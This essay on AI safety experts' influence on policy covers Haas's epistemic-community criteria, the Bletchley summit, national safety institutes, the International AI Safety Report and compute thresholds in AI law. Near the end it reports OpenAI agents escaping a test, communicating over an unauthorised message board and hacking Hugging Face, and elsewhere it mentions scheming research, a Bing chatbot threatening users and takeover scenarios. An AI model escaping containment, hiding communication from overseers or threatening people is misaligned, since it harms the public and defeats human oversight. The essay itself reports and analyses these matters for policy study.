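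The study is a good account of how the community recruits and keeps its members. It is weaker evidence of influence, because it examined how the community sustains itself. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* nevertheless cites it in describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues also defined an epistemic community more loosely than Haas did. They required shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not shared causal beliefs or a common policy aim. Dunlop had already criticized this loose use of the term.

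The study largely leaves out rival communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety researchers are more inward-looking than anyone else. The authors' own position also matters, because the paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work, and one of the editors, Jenna Burrell, placed herself in the AI ethics community, the network's main academic rival. Burrell and Metcalf told Hendrix that other venues had rejected some of the papers, partly for being too negative or for generalising about people. Those rejections may well have been unfair, and AI safety researchers make a similar complaint about academic journals.

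### Haas's four criteria

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides the best evidence on what members believe, drawing on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, warned that they were not a representative sample, and could not get anyone from MIRI to take part.

**Principled beliefs.** Members agree that preventing a catastrophe from AI deserves far more effort than it gets, but for different reasons. Some are longtermists, who give great weight to everyone who might live in the future, so they think even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any good one could do today. A graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that the case for AI safety had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but that thinking about population ethics changed his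 mind. Others in effective altruism resisted the turn to AI, including the philosopher Peter Singer, who had reservations about putting extinction risks ahead of poverty. Members need not be longtermists, since anyone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can worry about people who are already alive. The network meets this criterion, though its members share only a general commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe.

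**Causal beliefs.** All 17 interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. They differed on how the harm would come about and what had made the risk worse. The numbers below do not add up to 17 because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone.

| Topic | Views among the interviewees |
|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 roughly yes, 4 roughly no |
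| An AI with the wrong goals could seize control | 7 accepted this story to some degree, 2 rejected it |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 likely, 1 unlikely |
| The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 probably bad, 1 thought OpenAI might be good on balance |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 against, 1 in favour |

Some interviewees feared extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions, or people slowly losing their say as AI took over more decisions, but did not expect a machine to seize power. An official with these fears needs quite different policies from one who fears a sudden takeover, so the network only partly meets the second criterion.

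**Notions of validity.** Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's claim that training an AI with rewards would inherently make it try to maximise the reward. Evan Hubinger defended the older work, saying researchers had no capable models to experiment on at the time, but he too now thought the best work was experimental.

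The conclusion survived the change, which is hard to reconcile with Haas's claim that experts withdraw once evidence undermines their causal beliefs. Jamie Bernardi thought the original picture, of a machine that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, had turned out wrong, but that a model might instead learn to seek power from the human writing in its training data. Keeping the conclusion need not be bad faith. Ozone scientists kept asking for controls while their own forecasts of the damage shrank, and they were right to. But an outsider cannot tell whether experts hold a well-supported conclusion or one they would hold whatever the evidence, unless they say in advance what would change their minds.

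**A common policy enterprise.** Most members favour outside testing of advanced models, independent audits and some regulation, but they disagree about whether these measures are close to enough. The pseudonymous writer aog describes two influential clusters in *aog's Shortform*. The one around MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop development. The other, around METR, Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques for the systems companies are building now.

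Nora Belrose, one of the interviewees who opposed a pause, thought it would leave researchers testing safety methods on weak models, cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and push development into places with looser rules. But if those methods do not work, a pause would give researchers time to find better ones. Interviewees disagreed as strongly about the AI companies. Concern for safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and Daniel Filan compared this to discovering that people worried about climate change had started the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi was more forgiving of OpenAI because releasing ChatGPT had given the public and governments some experience of the technology.

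The argument over open models, which anyone can download and alter, is partly about where the danger comes from. Four interviewees stressed carelessness at companies that keep their models private, while one worried more about people misusing open ones. The view a government accepts will determine whether it inspects companies or restricts what they may publish.

The four criteria fit two related communities better than the single one Ahmed and colleagues described. The network is still unusually cohesive by most of Cross's measures. Its members are closer socially than in their opinions. They take the same courses, work in the same buildings and, in the San Francisco Bay Area, often share houses.

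### Rival experts

Other experts also want to define AI for governments. Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, argues that epistemic communities helped turn AI into something governments could govern by competing to define it, its dangers and the right response, rather than only advising on an existing problem. This goes further than Haas did. In the fishing example, every government could at least see that the fish had gone, but AI experts have different problems in mind. One thinks of software that wrongly refuses people loans, and recommends audits and a right of appeal. Another thinks of a system that may one day act against its operators, and recommends tests before release. A third sees a race between countries and wants fewer rules.

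In *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, an earlier paper on the European Commission, Schopmans called AI a "future object", one that experts argue about more as it gains political importance, because they can't yet observe most of what they disagree about. Schopmans expected international organisations to act less decisively on such objects. The European Union nevertheless adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law covers both discrimination by hiring software and severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, so it seems lawmakers can respond to rival experts by addressing the concerns of each group.

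*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three camps: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. The critical scholars study existing harms, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Their main complaint is that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Engineers in the safety camp tend to answer that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

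Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and ethics camps are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled papers and authors by the keywords they used, and mapped who had co-written papers. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if two groups of this size had paired at random. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps.

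These figures fill the gap that Ahmed and colleagues left. Safety researchers worked within their own camp in 73.5 per cent of their collaborations and ethics researchers in 68.2 per cent, so neither camp is much more open than the other. The headline figure also makes the divide look more complete than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, about half had used keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed.

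The two sides often want the same policies. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, pointed out in *Big Picture AI Safety* that both favour more testing and independent audits. Some groups on the other side have also moved closer. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that the European organisation AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme claims about superintelligence weaken the analysis governments need.

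Accelerationists think regulation is premature and threatens innovation and national advantage. They need a research literature less because many officials already share their aim. Ahmed told Hendrix that American policymakers connect technology so closely with their country's dominance that any criticism of technology worries them, and that companies exploit this worry. Since 2025, US officials have also attacked the safety network directly.

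Industry experts are hard to classify. They know the models better than anyone, and many belong to the safety network, but their employers decide what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers, mostly for how they would look. DuPont's atmospheric scientist also worked for a company with a stake in the outcome, but he assessed public data on a panel that included scientists from outside such companies.

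In China the leading experts have much closer ties to the state. Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, studied the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is part of the industry ministry's system, and the Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Zhang describes both institutes as brokers that carry ideas between government, companies and universities, and in some cases between China and foreign experts. They do this in somewhat different ways because they have different ties to the government.

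These institutes are better described as brokers than as an epistemic community. Haas's experts keep to their professional judgement even when a government wants something else, and an institute inside a ministry's system has little room to do that. Brokers can still spread ideas. Since 2019, CISS has held private talks on military AI with American specialists, similar to the Pugwash meetings. The influence of such talks is hard to establish, a problem Adler also faced in Moscow, because a Chinese official who adopts a foreign idea may have had his own reasons.

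### The argument about insularity

Critics say that AI safety researchers mostly talk to one another. Many publish first on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, websites where readers comment quickly but there is no formal peer review. According to Transformer, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers why they avoided ordinary academic venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy.

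Hiring can also favor people already known to the network. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, found it much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. Eight of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* called the field too insular, with complaints ranging from off-putting jargon to ignorance of the social sciences. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, suspected that some members preferred the field to be insular. This insularity may have hurt the movement politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public fear into political action.

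Insularity can also distort research. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Enthusiasts for that research had read too much into chimpanzees' gestures. Summerfield and colleagues saw a similar danger in scheming papers, which came mostly from a small group of overlapping authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They still thought the risk of scheming was serious enough to deserve better experiments.

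Defenders of the network reply that peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and that some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Defenders also note that researchers throughout machine learning now post their papers before peer review, so the network is less unusual than it looks.

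Universities also rejected AI safety research first. Until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", in Krueger's words, and a computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would have lost his funding if he had worked on it. On dependence on donors, one reader of Transformer replied that anyone who cannot pay for their own research has to please somebody, whether a company, a university or a foundation.

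The most encouraging reply is that the field has grown. In 2019 the three main machine learning conferences accepted fewer than ten papers on AI safety, and more than half had an identifiable link to the network's organisations or funders. The first two of those conferences held in 2026 accepted about a thousand, and only around a sixth of those checked had such a link. Some links are hard to spot, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, most people who now publish on safety at these conferences seem to come from outside the network, and their papers have passed ordinary peer review.

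The interviews are a weaker defence than they first seem. The interviewer found more disagreement than expected, and the absence of MIRI probably means that the real range of opinion is wider still. But the interviewees had already accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe, and disagreed about how it might do so and how to respond. Such disagreement can correct many errors, but not an error in the shared premise. Four of the 17 also thought that too many members adopt the views of a few leaders, sometimes without noticing, so a hundred people who agree may represent only a handful of independent judgements. Bernardi found this more worrying now that governments were listening.

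None of these replies covers policy advice very well. Reviewers check conference papers, and anyone can read them, but much of the network's policy work consists of private memos and conversations with a few officials. This can be the most effective way to help a busy government, but rival experts can't correct mistakes in memos they never see.

Ahmed recommended disclosure. When a philosopher asked whether the community declared its funding and affiliations, as researchers funded by tobacco companies must, Ahmed replied that some forum users advised one another not to mention their links to effective altruism. This evidence is anecdotal, and many organisations in the network list their donors publicly. Transformer, for example, stated in its article on insularity that Coefficient Giving was its primary funder.

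## The Bletchley summit, AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Much of the AI safety network's advice reaches officials in private, so its influence is hard to trace. Britain in 2023 is easier to trace than most cases because the government announced nearly every step it took. In March, ministers wanted no new AI law or regulator. By November, they had brought 27 other countries to a summit on severe AI risks at Bletchley Park and were setting up a state body to test the most advanced models.

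### Britain's change of direction in 2023

In a white paper of 29 March 2023, ministers asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five general principles to AI. Ministers mentioned existential risk as one of several improbable dangers for officials to monitor. The table lists what followed.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Evidence of expert influence |
|---|---|---|
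| 24 April | The government promises £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Little. The stated aims are mostly to build up British AI and encourage its safe use |
| 24 May | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement mentions "existential threats" | Direct evidence of access, but for companies |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety | Timing only. The one-sentence statement on extinction had appeared eight days earlier |
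| 18 June | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes chair of the taskforce | Strong. In April he had published an essay urging a slower race to "God-like AI" |
| 7 September | The taskforce, now named after "frontier AI", lists its advisers and partners | Direct. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, the Center for AI Safety and the testing project that became METR |
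| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | Direct. He quotes the extinction statement in his speech |
| 1–2 November | The summit's members sign a declaration that warns of catastrophic harm, and leading companies agree to let governments test models before release | Direct for one result, a scientific report that Bengio would lead |

The evidence for how Britain carried out the policy is strong. The government named the taskforce's advisers, and within five months a fund for British AI had become a laboratory for studying AI's dangerous abilities. There is much weaker evidence of why Sunak wanted a summit. His announcement came just after both the extinction statement and his meeting with three chief executives, so the timing doesn't show which of them, if either, influenced him.

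Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the British shift to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. This fits Haas's sequence well, with the release of ChatGPT as the shock. But Cheung focuses more on ideas than on the people who brought them to Downing Street, and both scientists and chief executives had signed the extinction statement. We therefore can't conclude from the framing's success that independent experts supplied it.

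Governments could have framed the risks of AI differently. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) points to a German publisher that planned to replace editors with AI and to Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over its use in scripts. A government that saw these as the most urgent problem would have hired labour lawyers before people who could test a model's knowledge of pathogens.

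AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives a less flattering explanation, that executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harm. The meeting in May is consistent with this. But the white paper had already spared the companies new rules, so they had little need to warn of extinction to avoid regulation in Britain. By November they had also agreed to testing that nobody had asked of them in March.

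Sunak had his own reasons for holding a summit. In June he told a London audience that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, and a summit gave a middle-sized country something to lead. He would probably have done something about AI that year even without the network. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* counts the summit among the first three international initiatives on generative AI, with the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's reports, so other governments were reacting to ChatGPT too. The network most likely shaped the summit's subject and the institute's work, since few other experts would have told a government to spend its money on testing for dangerous abilities.

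People outside this circle had a slower route to government, through the public consultation on the white paper. It ran until 21 June and was still open when Sunak announced the summit. Powell and McKelvey took part in AI consultations in Britain and Canada. In *AI policymaking as drama*, they describe the role of experts in these consultations as ambivalent and find that hype and a sense of inevitability dominated.

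The experts changed what ministers worried about and funded, but they did not change the law. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in February 2024 the government confirmed the white paper's approach, which gave companies no new legal duties.

### What other governments copied

In London on the first day of the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute and pressed for a broader agenda. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, quotes her promise to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", which for Harris included threats to individuals and vulnerable communities as well as to humanity. The critics of the safety network had been asking for a similarly broad agenda.

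Other governments followed over the next year.

| Government | Start | Form and resources | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Part of the science ministry; £100 million at first, and over 100 technical staff by 2025 | None; it tests by agreement |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency; $10 million in 2024 | None; it tests by agreement |
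| Japan | February 2024 | An office that several ministries share | None; it mainly writes guidance |
| European Union | 2024 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission; over 100 staff | It can demand information, evaluate models and fine companies |
| Singapore | May 2024 | An existing university research centre with a new role | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | None of its own |
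| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years, much of it for research | None |

Most of these governments copied the idea of a small technical body that works with companies by consent, but adapted nearly everything else to their existing offices and budgets. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has the power to enforce a law, which the Commission proposed in 2021, well before Bletchley. The office was therefore not modelled on the British institute, although it joined the same international network.

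Christiano is one clear example of an expert who carried ideas between governments. He advised the British taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, the same month the two governments agreed to work together. By the end of that year they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries and say that Britain often helped set them up.

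The institute model also spread through software. The British institute gives away Inspect, its program for running tests on AI models, and several other national institutes and independent testers now use it, including some in the United States. An institute with six engineers can start testing in weeks if it adopts Inspect, and it will then tend to measure what Inspect makes easy to measure.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) welcome the growth of many overlapping bodies and say a single global regulator would be premature. They compare these bodies to the internet, where traffic can take another path if one connection fails. The comparison holds only if the bodies can work without one another, but nearly all the AI safety institutes depend on the same few American companies for access to their models.

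### What survived the changes of government

Haas expected experts to keep their influence once they had built it into offices and routines. Britain and the United States have tested that expectation since 2024.

Labour won the British election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, ruled out work on bias and free speech, and added a team on criminal misuse. The institute kept its staff and went on testing models for skill at hacking and weapons-making. The network cared most about those tests, so it lost little from the changes, while experts who worked on bias lost more.

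The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That February, Vice-President J. D. Vance had told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The centre kept its agreements with companies and continued testing, but it has struggled to keep a leader. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026).

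Meanwhile, model testing became more important to the White House. A presidential order of June 2026 asked companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the rules in August but did not publish them. By November, the centre's staff were reporting to the White House and had stopped publishing their research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

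The American office survived and its function grew, but it lost much of what made it a body of experts. Outside specialists can no longer check the centre's tests, and an official who answers to the president's staff is less free to report an unwelcome result. Haas's account of institutionalisation doesn't distinguish clearly enough between an office's survival and growth and its expert character.

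The British institute publishes a good deal and has the opposite weakness of depending on companies that another government can influence. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to have trouble balancing domestic priorities against a harsher international environment. That trouble came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The official reason was to make sure that the systems were secure before partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes another reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

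The institute had already begun to lose access to models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and a British law would be awkward to enforce against a company that could release its product elsewhere first. Sebenius's complaint that the theory of epistemic communities lacks an account of bargaining applies here, because Britain had the more experienced testers but the companies were in the United States.

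The AI Security Institute can do some work without anyone's permission, such as testing open models. It has found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its position is weaker with the newest closed models, which it was set up to examine.

The institute's political influence has, if anything, increased. On 30 November 2026, three years after Bletchley, Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute's directors believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Burnham belongs to a different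 party from the prime minister who hosted the summit, but he took his description of the problem from a body that the network had helped to build.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, Downing Street published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the day Burnham spoke, one day after the date on the letter. He may have changed his mind because of the warning, or he may have wanted expert backing for a speech he already meant to give. Second, Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the letter, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. Institutions are supposed to keep their influence after personal access ends, but de Zoete had both an institutional role and personal access.

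Some of the people involved have since moved to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford's new job makes it harder to treat independent experts and companies as separate explanations of what happened, though it doesn't prove anything about the advice he gave in 2023.

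### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a report on the science of AI safety. Sunak had cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC itself drew partly on the ozone assessments. An interim version of the AI safety report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

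The British government chose Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and its AI safety institute provides the secretariat. Bengio and a small group of lead writers recruit specialists to draft each part. About thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominate someone to an advisory panel. The panel and reviewers from companies and campaign groups comment on the drafts, and the writers then decide what to change. By Bommasani's count, 96 experts took part in the 2025 edition, including the panel members.

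Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report than over IPCC reports, where their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC procedure is slow and lets reluctant governments weaken sentences, but it also makes the text harder for them to disown later. Nobody has to approve the AI report, so it can be blunter and appear sooner, but ministers can ignore it with little consequence. The United States nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition and declined to back the 2026 edition.

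The International AI Safety Report can cite papers that have not passed peer review. Its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it sets out its methods, its limits and opposing views. Companies in this field announce important results in blog posts, so a stricter rule would leave out much of the subject. However, readers have to trust the writers' judgement, and many of the sources come from companies with products to sell.

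The report makes no policy recommendations, and it describes disagreements among experts. The 2025 edition, for instance, states that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This tells an official that experts are divided, but not how many hold each view or who they are. IPCC authors, by contrast, use fixed terms that correspond to ranges of probability, and dissenting comments can be attached to the text. Bommasani thinks the AI report is the best synthesis of evidence available and should remain a synthesis. He would leave forming a consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, partly because any scientist can take part, though he concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money.

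The report can also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition was finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better results on several tests. Bengio added a note about them at the front. The team has since published shorter updates between editions.

### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on research priorities. The second edition of the resulting paper, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Its 14-member steering committee includes the director of an association of frontier AI companies and five people who work at Chinese institutions. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office took part, but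 the contributor list includes nobody from CAISI.

Such a group can agree on research more easily than on rules. Bengio and colleagues say that sharing a research agenda puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. A Chinese laboratory and an American one can both endorse work on tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, without promising to run them. The consensus is real but limited to the part of the problem where the parties' interests conflict least.

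The United Nations has the most formal selection process. The General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February, after an open call for candidates and a recommendation by the secretary-general. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States voted against the appointments. Bommasani had already warned that American hostility might endanger the panel.

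The UN panel therefore represents the world best, and its members depend least on any single government or company, but it has the weakest connection to the companies whose unpublished results it would need to see. The Singapore document is the least representative and independent of the three but has the strongest connection to those companies. The International AI Safety Report, with British staff and authors mostly from universities, falls somewhere between the two.

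The warnings from the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel are less independent than their sponsors suggest, because the three share experts. Bengio chairs the report, helps to steer the Singapore Consensus and belongs to the UN panel. He also advised the British taskforce in 2023. Sören Mindermann has been a lead writer of both the report and the Singapore document. Some overlap is natural in a young field, and Bengio is among the most cited scientists alive.

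### Whether policy should wait for better evidence

Reports and tests give governments more evidence, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. California Governor Gavin Newsom said there wasn't enough when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophic harm, and Newsom wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

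Others made a more general case. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to wait until they understood the marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what computers can already do. If a chatbot explains a poison that library books already explain, the marginal risk is close to zero. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks.

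Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, where they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed it without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly racist remarks, but its subtler associations often survive the training that removes those remarks. And a clean record may be weak evidence of safety, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

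Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This argument is weaker, since a cigarette company's bad faith doesn't show that a request for evidence is wrong. Their stronger point is that, as they report, five of the evidence-based proposal's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the original article did not disclose. The critics' own ties deserve the same scrutiny. Krueger, for example, had helped the British taskforce plan its research in 2023.

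AlgorithmWatch accuses AI executives of almost the reverse, playing up future dangers. Both accounts can be right, because a company may well use whichever argument suits the rule it faces. AlgorithmWatch itself notes that experts for Meta and YouTube told a court the evidence of harm from addictive products was too weak.

The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between rules about substance, which limit what a company may build or sell, and rules about process, which require it to gather information and share it. Casper and colleagues list 15 process aims, such as model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A government can adopt these while still unsure how dangerous AI is, because they will help it find out.

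This makes the disagreement much narrower, because Bommasani and his co-authors had asked for strong evidence only before policies that commit a government heavily, and a duty to report accidents commits it to very little. By 2025 many of them were arguing in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. That September Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

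Two problems remain. The first is that paperwork costs a start-up relatively more than it costs Google, and it is wasted if no official has the time and skill to read it. The second is that a government may collect evidence for years without having decided what would change its policy. If ten years of incident reports contain nothing alarming, sceptics will call the danger imaginary, and those who are worried will reply that the space shuttle flew safely many times before the *Challenger* disaster.

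Events in 2026 have made it harder to argue that governments should simply wait for more research. Onwurah's letter describes how several OpenAI agents got out of a test that July, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. She asked the government what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them.

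## Computing thresholds in AI law

A law that makes AI companies test their models or report accidents has to define which companies it covers. Thousands of firms train models that sort mail or recommend films, and no regulator could read a safety plan for each of them. Since 2023 lawmakers have usually set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes a compute threshold as the most common legal definition of a frontier model. The best-known threshold, 10²⁶ operations, appeared in the appendix to a research paper in July 2023 and in an American presidential order that October.

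### Counting operations

Computer scientists usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with decimal points. A developer can estimate the total from two figures that it settles before training starts:

C ≈ 6ND

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust it.

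Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so only those count, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

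DeepSeek therefore used less than a tenth as many operations as Meta, yet its model matched or beat Meta's on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Llama 3.1 is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, though both are well below 10²⁶.

An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A company with 10,000 of these chips would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and a year to reach 10²⁶. On optimistic assumptions about prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for the final training run would cost roughly $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶.

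They also give the fullest account of why compute appeals to regulators as a measure. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a company that cuts compute to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. The company knows in advance how much compute it will use, so officials can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, during training. A cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the model's code. The cost of compute keeps most universities and start-ups below the threshold.

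Like the Basel risk weights, training compute gave officials in different countries a shared figure, although Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there was no standard way to measure it.

### How the number entered American policy

Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group of officials arrived at the White House in 2021 with "convictions about the importance of computing power". Their work led to the October 2022 limits on chip exports. Jason Matheny had hired Buchanan from the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

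Matheny, who was running RAND by April 2023, told a Senate subcommittee that he worried most about new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). In his written statement, he proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.) proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Its 24 authors came from think tanks, universities and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They needed a way to tell which planned models might be dangerous, and admitted that no rigorous method existed. An appendix lists several options, including covering any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP".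 They had no "definite recommendation", but suggested exempting every model below that level at first, so that small developers would not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and what they found when they tried to make it misbehave. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered large computing clusters.

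RAND's role in this is fairly well documented, though much of the evidence comes from an opponent. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in a letter that Matheny had openly said RAND helped with the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the threshold.

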